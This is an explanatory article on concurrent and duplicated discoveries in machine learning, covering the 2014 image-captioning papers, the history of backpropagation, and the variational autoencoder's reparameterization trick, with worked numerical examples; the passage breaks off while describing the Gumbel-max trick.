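# Concurrent and duplicated discoveries in machine learning and alignment research

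## How to tell an independent duplicate from a shared idea

Multiple discovery occurs when two or more people or groups reach the same result without one having taken it from the other. The standard historical example is calculus, which Newton and Leibniz each worked out in the seventeenth century. There are also many cases in machine learning, where programs learn their behaviour from data instead of following hand-written rules, and in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend. Some of these discoveries were decades apart, others only days. These cases bear on who deserves credit. They also bear on how much later a result would have come if the group that found it had never started, which matters to anyone choosing what to work on.

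The hard part of the definition is "without one having taken it from the other". In late 2014, for example, several groups released papers on software that writes a sentence about a photograph. The first, *Explain Images with Multimodal Recurrent Neural Networks* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2014), came out in October from the Chinese search company Baidu and the University of California, Los Angeles. Google's *Show and Tell* (Vinyals, Toshev and colleagues, 2014) followed in November, as did *Long-term Recurrent Convolutional Networks for Visual Recognition and Description* (Donahue, Hendricks and colleagues, 2014), from a group centred on Berkeley. *Deep Visual-Semantic Alignments for Generating Image Descriptions* (Karpathy and Li, 2014) presented a Stanford system, announced on the same Monday in November as Google's. A longer version of the Baidu paper, *Deep Captioning with Multimodal Recurrent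 Neural Networks (m-RNN)* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2014), listed six papers by other groups that had appeared soon after the original.

People discussing the papers online asked whether this was multiple discovery. One objection was that the groups may not have been very independent, because they cited many of the same works and the researchers probably had academic teachers in common not far back.

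### What the captioning systems had in common

Judging that requires a few technical terms. A neural network is a mathematical function made of many simple arithmetic steps arranged in layers. Each layer multiplies and adds the numbers from the layer before to produce a new list of numbers. The adjustable numbers in this arithmetic are the network's parameters; the image network that Karpathy and Li used had about 60 million. An activation is the list of numbers, or vector, that a layer produces for a given input.

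Developers set a network's parameters by training it, not by hand. They choose a loss, a number that grows as the network's outputs on example data get worse. They compute the gradient of the loss, which shows how a slight change in each parameter would change the loss. Training repeatedly moves all the parameters a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained network on a narrower set of data. Karpathy and Li, for instance, took a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and fine-tuned it on 200 classes of object.

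A language model is a network that assigns a probability to each possible next word, given the words so far. The captioning groups built theirs from recurrent networks, which process a sentence one word at a time and carry a running vector from each word to the next. (Most language models now use the transformer instead, a design that Google researchers introduced in 2017. It can process all the words of a passage in parallel, and each word's vector draws on the vectors of other words.)

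A captioning system of the 2014 kind is a language model with one extra input, the image. For an image *I* and a sentence with words *S*₀ to *S*ₙ, Vinyals and colleagues trained their network to maximise

log p(S | I) = Σₜ log p(Sₜ | I, S₀, …, Sₜ₋₁)

The network should give a high probability to each word that a human annotator wrote, given the picture and the words before it. The loss is the negative sum of the log probabilities of those words. Mao and colleagues minimised the same quantity, averaged over words, plus a penalty on large parameters. The Berkeley and Stanford groups also trained on the log probability of the correct words. All four took their description of the image from a convolutional network, a type suited to pictures, that had already been trained to classify images.

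They differed in which recurrent network they used and where they fed in the image. Two groups used an LSTM, a recurrent network with gates that control what the running vector keeps and drops.

| Paper | Date of preprint | Recurrent network | Where the image enters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mao and colleagues | October 2014 | Simple | With every word, in a separate layer |
| Vinyals and colleagues | November 2014 | LSTM | Once, before the first word |
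| Donahue and colleagues | November 2014 | LSTM | With every word |
| Karpathy and Li | December 2014 | Simple | Once, at the first step |

The groups disagreed outright on the last column. Vinyals and colleagues tried feeding in the image at every step and got worse results, which they attributed to the network fitting noise in the images. Karpathy and Li also found that feeding it in once worked better. Mao and colleagues argued that the image should come in with every word but stay out of the recurrent layer, leaving that layer more capacity for the sentence. Vinyals and colleagues called Mao's system "very similar" to theirs and the differences "seemingly insignificant", yet credited those differences with their own substantially better scores. Mao and colleagues later claimed the best results on almost every measure.

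### Terms, and four questions

A duplicate is a result that two or more groups reached in versions similar enough that either could replace the other. It is a concurrent discovery if each group had the result before the other's was public. It is a rediscovery if the earlier result was already public but the later group did not know of it. If the later group knew the earlier result and worked from it, it produced follow-up work, not a duplicate. The gap is the time between the dates when two versions first became public.

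The online objection was about a common precursor, meaning an earlier paper, post or tool on which both groups built. The captioning groups had some. Vinyals and colleagues named machine translation as their main inspiration. Researchers had recently shown that one recurrent network, the encoder, could turn a sentence into a vector, and that a second, the decoder, could turn the vector into a sentence in another language. The Google group replaced the encoder with an image network, a move they described as "natural". Donahue and colleagues proposed what they called a multimodal analogue of the same translation models. A closer precursor was a network built by Kiros and colleagues, which predicted the next word of a caption from the image and a fixed number of preceding words (five, by the Baidu group's account). Both Mao and colleagues and Karpathy and Li presented their recurrent networks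 as a way past that limit.

The objection is right that the papers share a precursor, but they can still be duplicates, because two groups can start from the same place and take the next step separately. A common precursor does change what we can conclude from the duplication. The captioning papers are good evidence that, once the translation models and the trained image networks were public, several groups would combine them within months, but not that anyone would soon have found a replacement for the translation models.

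Four questions help to sort any claimed duplicate:

1. When did each result become public?
2. What did each group know of the other's work, and when?
3. Which precursor did they share?
4. How alike are the results?

For Google and Stanford, the answers suggest a concurrent discovery. The teams announced their work on the same day, and Motherboard's *Google and Stanford Just Released the Same Research on Neural Networks* found no sign of coordination between them. For Google and Baidu, the second question remains open. The Baidu preprint was public in October and the Google authors cited it, but the citation doesn't show whether they already had a working system by then. This was also a concurrent discovery if they did, but follow-up work if they took the design from the preprint.

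The answer to the fourth question depends on how closely one looks, and the question applies to individual results rather than whole papers. Karpathy and Li also built a model that matches phrases to regions of a picture, and Donahue and colleagues also labelled and described video. Neither result has a counterpart in the Google paper. But for someone who needed a neural captioner to build on, any of the four would have worked, and researchers treated them that way at the time. *Show, Attend and Tell*, a follow-up from February 2015, treats the combination of convolutional and recurrent networks as a single advance and credits it with the recent improvement in captioning. Similar performance is weaker evidence, because two quite different methods can earn the same score. In *Show and Tell*, a retrospective on the 2015 captioning competition, Vinyals, Toshev and colleagues (2016) reported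 that Google had tied for first place with a team from Microsoft Research.

### What counts as evidence

A preprint is a paper that its authors put on a public server without waiting for peer review. The server dates each one, so preprints are the usual evidence of when a result became public. But the date shows only that the group had the result by that day, and the idea may be a month or two years older. Some groups post a draft early to have a dated claim, while others hold it back for a conference deadline.

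A paper can be public before its preprint is posted. The preprint of the Stanford captioning paper dates from December 2014, but Motherboard's reporter had linked to the paper when covering the announcement in November. Authors can also revise a preprint without changing its original date. *From Captions to Visual Concepts and Back* (2014), another of the November captioning preprints, cites a paper from April 2015. A remark about a rival's work may therefore have been added months after the date on the preprint, so only the first version is safe evidence of what a group knew when it first posted.

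Many authors add a note on concurrent work. Karpathy and Li, at Stanford, wrote that several closely related preprints had appeared "during the submission of this work". Mao and colleagues, at Baidu, wrote that much the same set of papers appeared "shortly after" their own, and that later preprints on the subject cited it. Both accounts can be true, but each also suits the people who wrote it. Karpathy and Li's account makes them one of several groups who arrived at the same time, while Mao and colleagues' account makes them first.

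Acknowledgements sometimes reveal contact between groups that the main text leaves out, such as when a member of one group read the other's draft. A missing name proves little, because authors forget people and conversations. Some thanks are only a courtesy and don't indicate collaboration, as when Mao and colleagues "gratefully acknowledge" the later papers that cited them.

Researchers' own testimony is another kind of evidence. Karpathy told Motherboard that he had not heard of the Google project, or of similar ones at various universities, until very recently. This is the most direct evidence available of what the Stanford group knew, and it carries considerable weight because he gave it at the time. But he was one person speaking for one team, and "very recently" might mean days or weeks. Business Standard's *A software that reads images as humans do* described the two groups as working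 independently, but that is a reporter's summary rather than testimony from a second witness. Reporters are also unreliable on technical details. Motherboard gave the image network 60 million "nodes", where Karpathy and Li had counted 60 million parameters. Testimony given years later is weaker still, because by then the witnesses know which results became famous and have credit to defend.

All of this evidence comes from groups that published. Pre-emption, in which a published result leads others to drop the same work or never start it, usually leaves no record. For example, a laboratory two months short of a working captioner in November 2014 had good reason to switch to another project. Counts of known duplicates are therefore too low, and it is hard to prove that a contribution is a singleton, meaning one with no known independent duplicate.

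### Conference rules on contemporaneous work

A conference referee may want to reject a submission for repeating a paper that came out a few weeks earlier. The three main general machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, each have a rule for such cases.

For its 2026 conference, NeurIPS (2026) generally counts papers that appeared online after 1 March 2026 as contemporaneous, whether they are preprints or published. Referees may not reject a submission on the basis of a comparison with these papers, but authors should still cite and discuss them and, as far as feasible, compare results with them. However, any paper that influenced the submission is prior work, whatever its date. NeurIPS also gives extra scrutiny to submissions that closely resemble contemporaneous papers, to catch plagiarism and missing credit.

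ICML 2026 did not require authors to discuss work made public less than two months before its full-paper deadline of 28 January 2026, and reviewers were to treat such work as concurrent. ICLR 2026 also used a two-month window, from 24 July to its deadline of 24 September 2025, but counted only publication at a peer-reviewed venue. Authors did not have to compare their work with a paper that existed only as a preprint, though ICLR strongly encouraged them to cite any they knew of. This ICLR rule is from the previous round, since submissions for ICLR 2027 closed on 16 September 2026.

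The organisers evidently expect overlap within about two months to be common enough to need a standing instruction, and innocent enough that it should not get a paper rejected. But the instruction doesn't show how common overlap is, just as conference rules against plagiarism don't show that most authors plagiarise. Finding out requires counts of actual papers.

The windows are also conventions for treating authors fairly, and they don't establish whether work was independent. Under ICML's rule, a group that submitted a captioning paper in mid-November 2014 could have treated Baidu's October preprint as concurrent even if they had learned from it. Two groups that knew nothing of each other's work and published three months apart would fall outside the window. NeurIPS comes closer to testing independence by making an exception for influence, but referees mostly have to take the authors' word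 about whether they were influenced.

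## Backpropagation, 1960 to 1986

Backpropagation is the standard way to compute the gradient of a neural network's loss. Engineers, numerical analysts and neural-network researchers worked it out separately over about 25 years, most of them unaware that anyone had done so before. The general form of the method, which works for any numerical computer program, is called reverse-mode differentiation.

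### One backward pass, step by step

A simple example is a network with one input, one hidden unit and one output. Its parameters are two weights, 0.5 and 3. In the forward pass, the network multiplies an input of 2 by the first weight to get a hidden value of 1, then multiplies that by the second weight to get an output of 3. If the target is 1 and the loss is half the squared error, the loss is ½(3 − 1)² = 2.

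The backward pass starts at the loss and works towards the input.

1. The derivative of half the squared error is the output minus the target, 3 − 1 = 2. A small rise in the output would therefore raise the loss by twice as much.
2. The output is the second weight times the hidden value, so the gradient for the second weight is 2 × 1 = 2.
3. By the same reasoning, the derivative for the hidden value is 2 × 3 = 6.
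4. The hidden value is the first weight times the input, so the gradient for the first weight is 6 × 2 = 12.

The first weight's gradient of 12 can be checked by raising that weight from 0.5 to 0.51. The output becomes 3.06 and the loss rises from 2 to about 2.12, an increase about 12 times the change in the weight. One training step of 0.01 times the gradient, taken from the original weights, changes them to 0.38 and 2.98 and reduces the loss from 2 to about 0.8.

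Each step applies the chain rule of calculus. For a program that computes a series of values u, write ūⱼ for the derivative of the final result with respect to the value uⱼ. Then

ūⱼ = Σᵢ ūᵢ · ∂uᵢ/∂uⱼ

where the sum runs over every later value uᵢ that the program computes directly from uⱼ. Units in real networks usually also apply a nonlinear function to their weighted sum. The backward pass then multiplies by the slope of that function as well, a detail that turns out to matter for the history.

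### Why the gradient is cheap

Another way to find the gradient is to change each parameter slightly and run the network again. For Karpathy and Li's image network, that would take about 60 million extra forward passes per training step. Philip Wolfe, an optimisation researcher, wrote in 1982 that people commonly believed gradients required this much work. He said that, with some care, computing a function and its gradient together usually took about 1.5 times as much work as computing the function alone.

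The mathematician Andreas Griewank, himself one of the rediscoverers, calls this the cheap gradient principle. Griewank (2012) argues for it one operation at a time in *Who Invented the Reverse Mode of Differentiation?*. Each elementary operation in the forward pass requires one matching update in the backward pass, and that update takes at most a fixed multiple of the operation's own computation. For example, a multiplication requires two more multiplications in the backward pass, one for each factor, making three in all. The same bound therefore holds for the whole program, regardless of the number of parameters. For general programs, Baydin, Pearlmutter and colleagues (2015), in *Automatic Differentiation in Machine Learning*, put the multiple below 6, and typically at 2 to 3.

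Backpropagation saves work by reusing intermediate results. If the hidden unit in the example had a thousand inputs, the backward pass would compute the 6 once and use it for all thousand weights. Tracing every route from each weight to the loss separately would repeat most of the work, and the number of routes typically grows exponentially with the depth of the calculation.

The principle holds for a single final number, such as a loss. With several outputs, the amount of computation rises in proportion to their number. The backward pass also needs the intermediate values of the forward pass (the hidden value of 1 in step 2, for example), so the computer must store or recompute them. Griewank notes that this was a serious concern when computers had very little memory.

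### From flight paths to compilers

Control theorists, who study how to steer a system over time, were the first to develop the ideas behind backpropagation. Henry J. Kelley published *Gradient theory of optimal flight paths* in 1960, according to his Wikipedia entry. An engineer planning a flight path chooses control settings for every moment to minimize one final number, such as the fuel burnt. An early setting affects that number only through the aircraft's position and speed at every later moment. A layered network has the same structure, with layers in place of moments and weights in place of control settings. Arthur Bryson developed formulas similar to Kelley's over the next two years, and in 1962 Stuart Dreyfus found a simpler derivation that needed only the chain rule.

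Dreyfus (1990) later made the connection exact in *Artificial neural networks, back propagation, and the Kelley-Bryson gradient procedure*. He showed that if all the training examples are joined into one large network, training it becomes a standard optimal control problem, and he concluded that neural-network researchers had rediscovered the Kelley-Bryson formulas. Dreyfus had his own priority to defend, but Yann LeCun, one of those researchers, had already conceded much the same in 1988. LeCun wrote that some algorithms in the control literature were so close to backpropagation that one could credit the Soviet mathematician Lev Pontryagin with it.

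The control theorists' method does not match backpropagation exactly. In *Who invented backpropagation?* (2014), the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, who has spent years arguing over the history of the field, points out that they passed derivatives back from one stage to the previous one using full matrices. They did not explicitly address links that skip stages or the computation saved when most links are missing. He allows that they may have found these improvements too obvious to mention.

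Ostrovskii used the method on models of chemical processes. Griewank dates this to about 1965, but Ostrovskii and his co-authors did not publish until 1971, shortly after Seppo Linnainmaa, a student in Helsinki. Linnainmaa recalls that he thought of the method in 1970, while he was in a park in Copenhagen.

Linnainmaa wanted to know how rounding errors build up in a long calculation. A computer stores numbers with limited precision, so every operation adds a tiny error, which then passes through all the later operations. The error's effect on the final result depends on the derivative of that result with respect to the value at that step. One backward pass computes all of these derivatives. Linnainmaa described the method in his 1970 master's thesis, with Fortran code, but the thesis was in Finnish and he published nothing from it in English until 1976. He also didn't present it as an efficient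 way to compute gradients. Griewank reports that the work got little response until he, Griewank, telephoned Linnainmaa in the late 1980s.

Paul Werbos came closest to bringing the method into neural-network research early. He devised it around 1971 as a doctoral student at Harvard, and later said he had done so by turning Freud's notion of psychic energy into mathematics. He took it to Marvin Minsky at MIT as a way to train networks with several layers, but Minsky turned him away. Werbos's thesis committee first doubted that the method would work. After he convinced them with a simpler write-up, they told him it was too trivial for a doctorate. He said the doubters included Yu-Chi Ho, whose 1969 book with Bryson on optimal control contains a closely related algorithm. Werbos got his degree in 1974 by using the method to fit a political scientist's model of nationalism.

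Most of this story comes from interviews Werbos gave about twenty years later, when he had a claim to defend. Minsky confirmed part of it in a separate interview, saying that he knew Werbos had had the idea but hadn't considered it practical. The thesis contains only a preliminary discussion of neural networks. According to Schmidhuber, the first specific application of backpropagation to neural networks was in a paper Werbos presented in 1981.

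Bernt Speelpenning came to the method from another field, the design of compilers, which translate code into machine instructions. Bill Gear had asked him to automatically generate efficient derivative code for certain differential equations. Baydin and colleagues credit Speelpenning's 1980 work as the first truly automatic version of the method, because his software could take an ordinary program and carry out the whole transformation.

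### Why Rosenblatt, Widrow and Hoff missed it

Neural network researchers, who had the most obvious use for backpropagation, were already at work in 1960. Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron had a hidden layer, but he usually wired it at random and trained only the output layer, because he knew the correct output for each example but had no such target for the hidden units. The name comes from his 1962 book, which describes a "back-propagating error correction procedure". However, this procedure used rules of thumb to guess the hidden units' errors, and he did not derive it from a gradient.

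Bernard Widrow and Marcian Hoff came even closer to backpropagation. They trained a single unit by gradient descent on its squared error, and tried for years to do the same with two layers, without success.

Widrow explained why in a later interview. The units in their networks had what he called sharp quantizers: each one added up its weighted inputs and then gave one of two outputs, depending on whether the sum passed a threshold. A graph of such a function is a step. Its slope is zero everywhere except at the jump, where it has no slope at all. The backward pass multiplies by the slope, so nothing gets through to the layer below. Suppose the hidden unit in the example above gave 1 for any positive sum and 0 otherwise. Raising the first weight from 0.5 to 0.51 would then leave the output at exactly 3, and the gradient for that weight would be 0 instead of 12. (A single unit escapes the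 problem because one can measure its error before the threshold, as Widrow and Hoff did.)

Replacing the step function with a sigmoid, a smooth S-shaped curve, solves the problem because a sigmoid has a usable slope. Widrow said that nobody knew anything about this at the time, and that his group "would have given our eye teeth" for something like backpropagation.

Step functions came from biology. In 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described neurons as devices that either fire or don't, and most network builders copied this model. Werbos recalled that Minsky still objected to departing from it in the early 1970s, on the grounds that everybody knew a neuron produced ones and zeros, and two non-biologists could not go around saying otherwise. The control theorists worked with quantities that change smoothly, such as the position and speed of an aircraft, so they had slopes to use from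 the start.

Widrow's explanation is convincing for his own machines but probably incomplete for the field as a whole. Rosenblatt's book has a section on perceptrons with continuous units, so at least one of the pioneers had considered them. Many researchers also distrusted gradient descent because they expected it to get stuck in a local minimum, where every small change makes the loss worse even though much better settings exist. Minsky gave this as one of his reasons for not pursuing Werbos's idea, and using smooth units would not have resolved this objection.

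### The cluster of the 1980s

In 1969 Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a book on the mathematical limits of networks with one trained layer. They also gave their "intuitive judgement" that extending the perceptron to many layers would be sterile, and called the question an important research problem. Funding and interest were already falling, and the book contributed to their collapse. But anyone who wanted to revive neural networks now knew they had to find a way to train the hidden layers.

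David Rumelhart, a psychologist in San Diego, had read *Perceptrons* and set out to find a learning rule for multilayer networks. He reached backpropagation in 1982 by extending the Widrow-Hoff rule, first treating the units as linear and then adding sigmoids. By Rumelhart's account, David Parker in the United States had a similar idea at about the same time. Parker published it in 1985, and LeCun published a related scheme in France the same year. *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986), the paper that most people read, presented the method in *Nature*.

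Part of the delay between 1982 and 1986 was due to Geoffrey Hinton, who at first thought backpropagation was not worth pursuing. When Rumelhart told him about it, Hinton answered with a symmetry argument from Rosenblatt's book. If two hidden units start with the same weights, they get the same gradients and stay identical. Starting from random weights removes this problem. Hinton then objected that the method would get stuck in local minima. He also tried it in an experiment on how fast a network relearns something it has partly lost, did not get the effect he wanted, and lost interest.

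Hinton preferred the Boltzmann machine, a network of random on-off units that he had developed with Terrence Sejnowski. Its learning rule was simple, and he found it far more beautiful than backpropagation, but it was very slow because it depended on the difference between two noisy measurements. After more than a year of trying to improve it, he went back to backpropagation "in a moment of desperation" and wrote a program over a weekend. He first tested it on a network that had to pass eight different signals through three hidden units. The hidden weights did not look like the tidy binary codes he expected, and he was about to give up on backpropagation again when he noticed that the error was zero.

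Hinton told this story in the 1990s, and someone trying to strengthen a claim to priority would not invent it. It also suggests that even a specialist could hear about the algorithm from its discoverer and not see what it was good for.

| Discoverer | Problem | Had the method by | Made it public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kelley | Flight paths | 1960 | 1960 |
| Ostrovskii | Chemical processes | About 1965 | 1971 |
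| Linnainmaa | Rounding errors | 1970 | 1970, in Finnish |
| Werbos | A model of intelligence | About 1971 | 1974 |
| Speelpenning | Automatic derivative code | 1980 | 1980 |
| Parker | Training hidden layers | About 1982 | 1985 |
| LeCun | Training hidden layers | 1985 | 1985 |
| Rumelhart | Training hidden layers | 1982 | 1986 |
| Griewank | Gradients for optimisation | 1987 | 1989 |

Researchers in different fields rediscovered the method at irregular intervals over decades, each for a different purpose. Within neural-network research, three people or groups reached it within a few years of one another and published within about a year. They were working on the same problem, and at least Rumelhart built on earlier work available to all of them: *Perceptrons*, the Widrow-Hoff rule and Rosenblatt's idea of sending errors backward.

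Publication in one field did little to prevent rediscovery in another. Griewank independently rediscovered the method in the summer of 1987, a year after the *Nature* paper. He had just arrived at Argonne National Laboratory, where his colleague Jorge Moré challenged him to find a function whose gradient required substantially more computation than evaluating the function itself. Baydin and colleagues write that researchers in machine learning and automatic differentiation were largely unaware of each other's work until very recently.

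Rumelhart, Parker and LeCun appear to have discovered backpropagation concurrently in the 1980s, although it was a rediscovery of earlier work by Linnainmaa and the control theorists. Rumelhart said that he learned of Parker's and LeCun's work only after his own discovery, and Baydin and colleagues give the same order of events for Parker. The three never openly disputed priority, which is some further evidence that they worked independently.

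Werbos believed that the idea had spread from him by word of mouth, though he did not accuse anyone of plagiarism. He remembered a party near Harvard at which a stranger had heard that someone was writing a thesis on a way to get all the derivatives in one pass. He also said that in 1981 he had asked Charles Smith, then at MIT, to fund work on the method, and that Smith turned him down and later helped to fund Rumelhart's group. Rumelhart denied any influence and said he had never heard of Werbos until well after publication. If Werbos's account is right, the idea could have reached Rumelhart's group through Smith, but no one has produced evidence that it did. Rumelhart's path to the idea through the Widrow-Hoff rule also makes sense without any influence from Werbos.

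### Who was first, and who made the difference

Schmidhuber credits Linnainmaa with inventing backpropagation. In 2014, he argued that Linnainmaa's 1970 thesis apparently contained the first explicit description of efficient backpropagation in arbitrary networks, including sparsely connected ones, although Linnainmaa did not mention neural networks. *Annotated History of Modern AI and Deep Learning* (Schmidhuber, 2022) gives the same date for the invention, 1960 for a precursor, and 1982 for the first use in neural networks, when Werbos's 1981 conference paper appeared in print. In that paper, Schmidhuber acknowledges an apparent conflict of interest. He has other priority claims in the field, including one over "fast weights", a forerunner of some later attention methods.

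The dispute became personal in 2020, after the Honda Foundation had given Hinton its 2019 prize. Schmidhuber published a long critique of the announcement, which he said credited Hinton with backpropagation and other inventions that belonged to people Hinton had failed to cite. Hinton replied in a Reddit post that Synced's *Who Invented Backpropagation?* quotes at length: "I have never claimed that I invented backpropagation." He wrote that Rumelhart had invented it independently, long after people in other fields, and admitted that the group had not known of the earlier inventors when it first published. He did claim to have shown clearly that the method could learn interesting internal representations, which are useful features that the hidden units learn without anyone specifying them. He said this demonstration made backpropagation popular.

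Schmidhuber's and Hinton's positions are closer than their tone suggests. Schmidhuber had written in 2015 that a method's inventor should get credit for inventing it and its populariser for popularising it, and that anyone who reinvents something must say so once they find out. Hinton's reply accepts the first point. Schmidhuber's complaint about the second is fair, at least for the early record, because the *Nature* paper introduced backpropagation as a "new learning procedure". Hinton's admission covers the first publications, and it came more than thirty years after them.

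Whether Linnainmaa counts as the inventor also depends on what one means by the invention. Kelley and Bryson had the backward recursion in the early 1960s. Linnainmaa has the best claim, by date of publication, to the general algorithm for any network of operations, and Werbos has the best claim to its use in training neural networks.

Rumelhart said of the various inventors of backpropagation, "I consider them independent discoveries, at least three and maybe more." He granted that his group might have searched the literature better, but he thought the earlier discoverers had not done much with the method, while his own group had realised what they could do with it.

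None of this settles who made the difference, because the first person to discover a method may not be the one others learned it from. One way to test this is to imagine the history without each person.

Neural-network research would probably have gone much the same way without Linnainmaa. Rumelhart reached the method by another route, and other researchers hardly cited Linnainmaa's thesis for decades. Even Griewank, who did more than most to revive reverse-mode differentiation, found the method independently before he telephoned Linnainmaa. Linnainmaa still has priority, but we can infer little about his influence from that.

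Without Rumelhart, the algorithm would have appeared no later, since Parker and LeCun had both published by 1985. It is harder to say whether anyone would have noticed it. Hinton's claim concerns that recognition, and he has support from people with no stake in his share of the credit. Widrow wrote in 1990 that the 1986 publication was unquestionably the most influential development in neural networks of the preceding decade. LeCun, whose own version was a year older, wrote in 1988 that people should not overlook the 1986 publication's historical importance. Stanford HAI's *From Brain to Machine* likewise presents it as the point at which networks began correcting errors in earlier layers as well as the final one, though the Boltzmann machine had already trained hidden units, slowly.

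It is less clear that the demonstration needed Hinton in particular. Rumelhart had shown the method to Sejnowski in 1983, and Sejnowski found it to be about ten times faster than the Boltzmann machine. He later trained NETtalk, a network with 18,629 weights that learned to read text aloud and appeared on television. So another striking demonstration was not far off. But because Sejnowski learned the method from Rumelhart, his work isn't independent evidence of what would have happened without Rumelhart's group.

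Papert told an interviewer that backpropagation was not the reason the field had taken off, since everybody had long known about gradient descent and nobody was paying attention. He said the experiments of 1986 were so small that anyone could have run them in the 1960s. Minsky thought the computers of 1970 were perhaps too slow and too expensive. Both men were defending their book, which the new results had cast doubt on, and Papert's claim that everybody knew is hard to reconcile with Widrow's years of failure. Still, Werbos's experience gives Papert's argument some support. By about 1971 Werbos had the algorithm and a clear idea of how to use it on networks with several layers, and he had explained it to one of the most influential people in AI, but neural-network research did not revive for more than a decade.

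## Generative models, 2013 to 2022

A generative model produces new examples that resemble its training data, such as pictures of faces or handwritten digits. Three times between 2013 and 2022, researchers building these models ran into a calculation that they could not backpropagate through, or could only with a great deal of computation. Each time, two or three groups published nearly the same solution within about two months of each other.

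These are duplicates by common derivation. The groups had the same problem, knew the same mathematics and arrived at the same formula, sometimes in different notation. Their results are easier to compare than those of the captioning systems because one can put the formulas side by side.

### The variational autoencoder

One kind of generative model uses a network, the decoder, to turn a short random vector, z, into an example, x. Training should make the decoder give real examples a high probability. But the probability of an example is an average over every z that might have led to it, and nobody can compute that average exactly when the decoder is a neural network.

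Kingma and Welling (2013), in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, got around this by adding a second network, the encoder. So did Rezende, Mohamed and Wierstra (2014), in *Stochastic Backpropagation and Approximate Inference in Deep Generative Models*. The encoder takes an example x and outputs the mean and standard deviation of a bell curve over z. This curve, q(z | x), approximates the range of z values that could have produced x. Both groups trained the two networks together on a quantity that can never exceed the log probability they really wanted to raise:

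log p(x) ≥ E[log p(x | z)] − KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z))

The first term on the right is high when the decoder can rebuild x from a z sampled from the encoder's distribution. The second, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far that distribution is from p(z), the fixed distribution the model samples z from when it generates new examples.

The difficulty is in the random draw. The backward pass can compute how the loss changes with z, but z came out of a random number generator, and there is no obvious derivative of a random draw with respect to the mean and standard deviation behind it. The solution, now known as the reparameterization trick, is to draw the noise separately:

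z = mean + standard deviation × noise

The noise ε is drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, which has no parameters to train. The only other operations are one multiplication and one addition, and backpropagation can compute gradients through both.

Suppose the encoder outputs a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and the loss is simply z².

1. A noise value of 1 gives z = 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5. The slope of z² there is 3. The gradient for the mean is 3 × 1 = 3, and the gradient for the standard deviation is the slope times the noise, 3 × 1 = 3.
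2. A noise value of −1 gives z = 0.5, where the slope is 1. The gradients are 1 for the mean and −1 for the standard deviation.
3. The averages over the two draws are 2 and 1.

The exact answer is the same. The expected value of z² is the mean squared plus the standard deviation squared, and its derivatives are 2 × 1 = 2 and 2 × 0.5 = 1. (Two draws seldom match so neatly, but the average over many draws approaches the exact gradient.)

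The score-function estimator, an existing way to get such gradients, multiplies the loss itself by the derivative of the log probability of the draw. It works even when the loss has no derivative. For the two draws above, its estimates for the mean are 4.5 and −0.5. They also average 2, but they are further apart and one has the wrong sign. Kingma and Welling considered the estimator too noisy to be practical for their purposes. Rezende and colleagues showed that its variance grows in proportion to the number of latent variables (the entries of z), while the variance of their own method stays below a constant.

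Kingma and Welling, at the University of Amsterdam, posted their preprint in December 2013. Rezende and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, posted theirs less than seven weeks later, on 16 January 2014. Kingma and Welling wrote that the DeepMind work "was developed independently of ours", and Rezende and colleagues wrote that the two approaches "were developed simultaneously". Kingma and Welling must have added their remark in a revision, since the DeepMind paper was not yet public when they first posted. Neither remark was recorded at the time of the work, but the two accounts agree, and neither group used its account to claim priority. The evidence for concurrent discovery is better here than for any pair of the captioning papers.

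The groups also reached the formula by different routes, which is further evidence that neither copied the other. Kingma and Welling started from the trick and listed the families of distributions for which it works. Rezende and colleagues started from two theorems about bell curves, which Price published in 1958 and Bonnet in 1964, that turn the gradient of an average into an average of gradients. The theorem for the curve's spread requires second derivatives, which take a lot of computation when there are many latent variables, so they replaced it with the same change of variables that Kingma and Welling used. Rezende's group called the result stochastic backpropagation.

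The DeepMind model can stack several layers of latent variables, while the Amsterdam paper's main example has one. But both groups tested on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and on the same small set of photographs of one face. Both also outperformed wake-sleep, a 1995 algorithm that trained an encoder alongside a decoder but used two objectives that did not add up to one consistent goal. Without the Amsterdam group's work, researchers would still have had the bound, the encoder and the usable gradient by the middle of January.

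### How much of it was new

A third paper, by Titsias and Lázaro-Gredilla, also has a claim to the reparameterization trick, though not to the autoencoder. *Doubly Stochastic Variational Bayes for non-Conjugate Inference* (2014) appeared at the same conference as the DeepMind paper. It presents a general algorithm for fitting statistical models using the gradient of the model's joint density, and demonstrates it on problems such as choosing variables in logistic regression. It could not have replaced either of the other two papers for someone who wanted a generative model of images. In *The Concrete Distribution* (2016), Maddison, Mnih and Teh credited all three groups with introducing the trick independently.

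Both groups cited earlier partial versions. Kingma and Welling noted that Salimans and Knowles had used a similar reparameterization in 2013 for a narrower class of distributions. Rezende and colleagues cited Opper and Archambeau, who applied the bell-curve theorems to a statistical problem in 2009, and Graves, who applied them to neural networks in 2011. Rezende's group remarked that the theorems did "not appear to be widely used".

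The mathematics had therefore been available for about fifty years, but demand for it had grown by late 2013. Stochastic variational inference, which fits approximate distributions on small random batches of data, had made it practical to train probabilistic models on large datasets, and several groups were looking for less noisy gradients to use with it. *Neural Variational Inference and Learning in Belief Networks* (Mnih and Gregor, 2014) appeared 15 days after the DeepMind preprint. Mnih and Gregor also trained an inference network against a variational bound, but for discrete variables, where the reparameterization trick fails. They kept the score-function estimator and found ways to reduce its noise.

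Kingma and Welling's names for the model, "variational auto-encoder", and the method, "reparameterization trick", became standard, while the DeepMind paper's term, "stochastic backpropagation", became less common. ICLR gave Kingma and Welling's paper its first Test of Time award in 2024. The award is little evidence of the two papers' relative merit, because the organisers considered only papers from ICLR 2013 and 2014, and the DeepMind paper had appeared at ICML. Researchers who build on the trick usually cite both.

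### Concrete and Gumbel-softmax

Many models need a random choice among categories, such as which word to produce or which part of an image to attend to. The reparameterization trick doesn't work directly for such choices. One can separate out the noise, using a recipe known as the Gumbel-max trick:

1. For each category, draw a random number u between 0 and 1 and compute the noise g = −log(−log u).
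2. Add this noise to the log of the category's probability to get a score.
3. Choose the category with the highest score.

This procedure picks each category with exactly the right probability, but its last step is discontinuous, which blocks the backward pass just as Widrow's sharp quantizers did.

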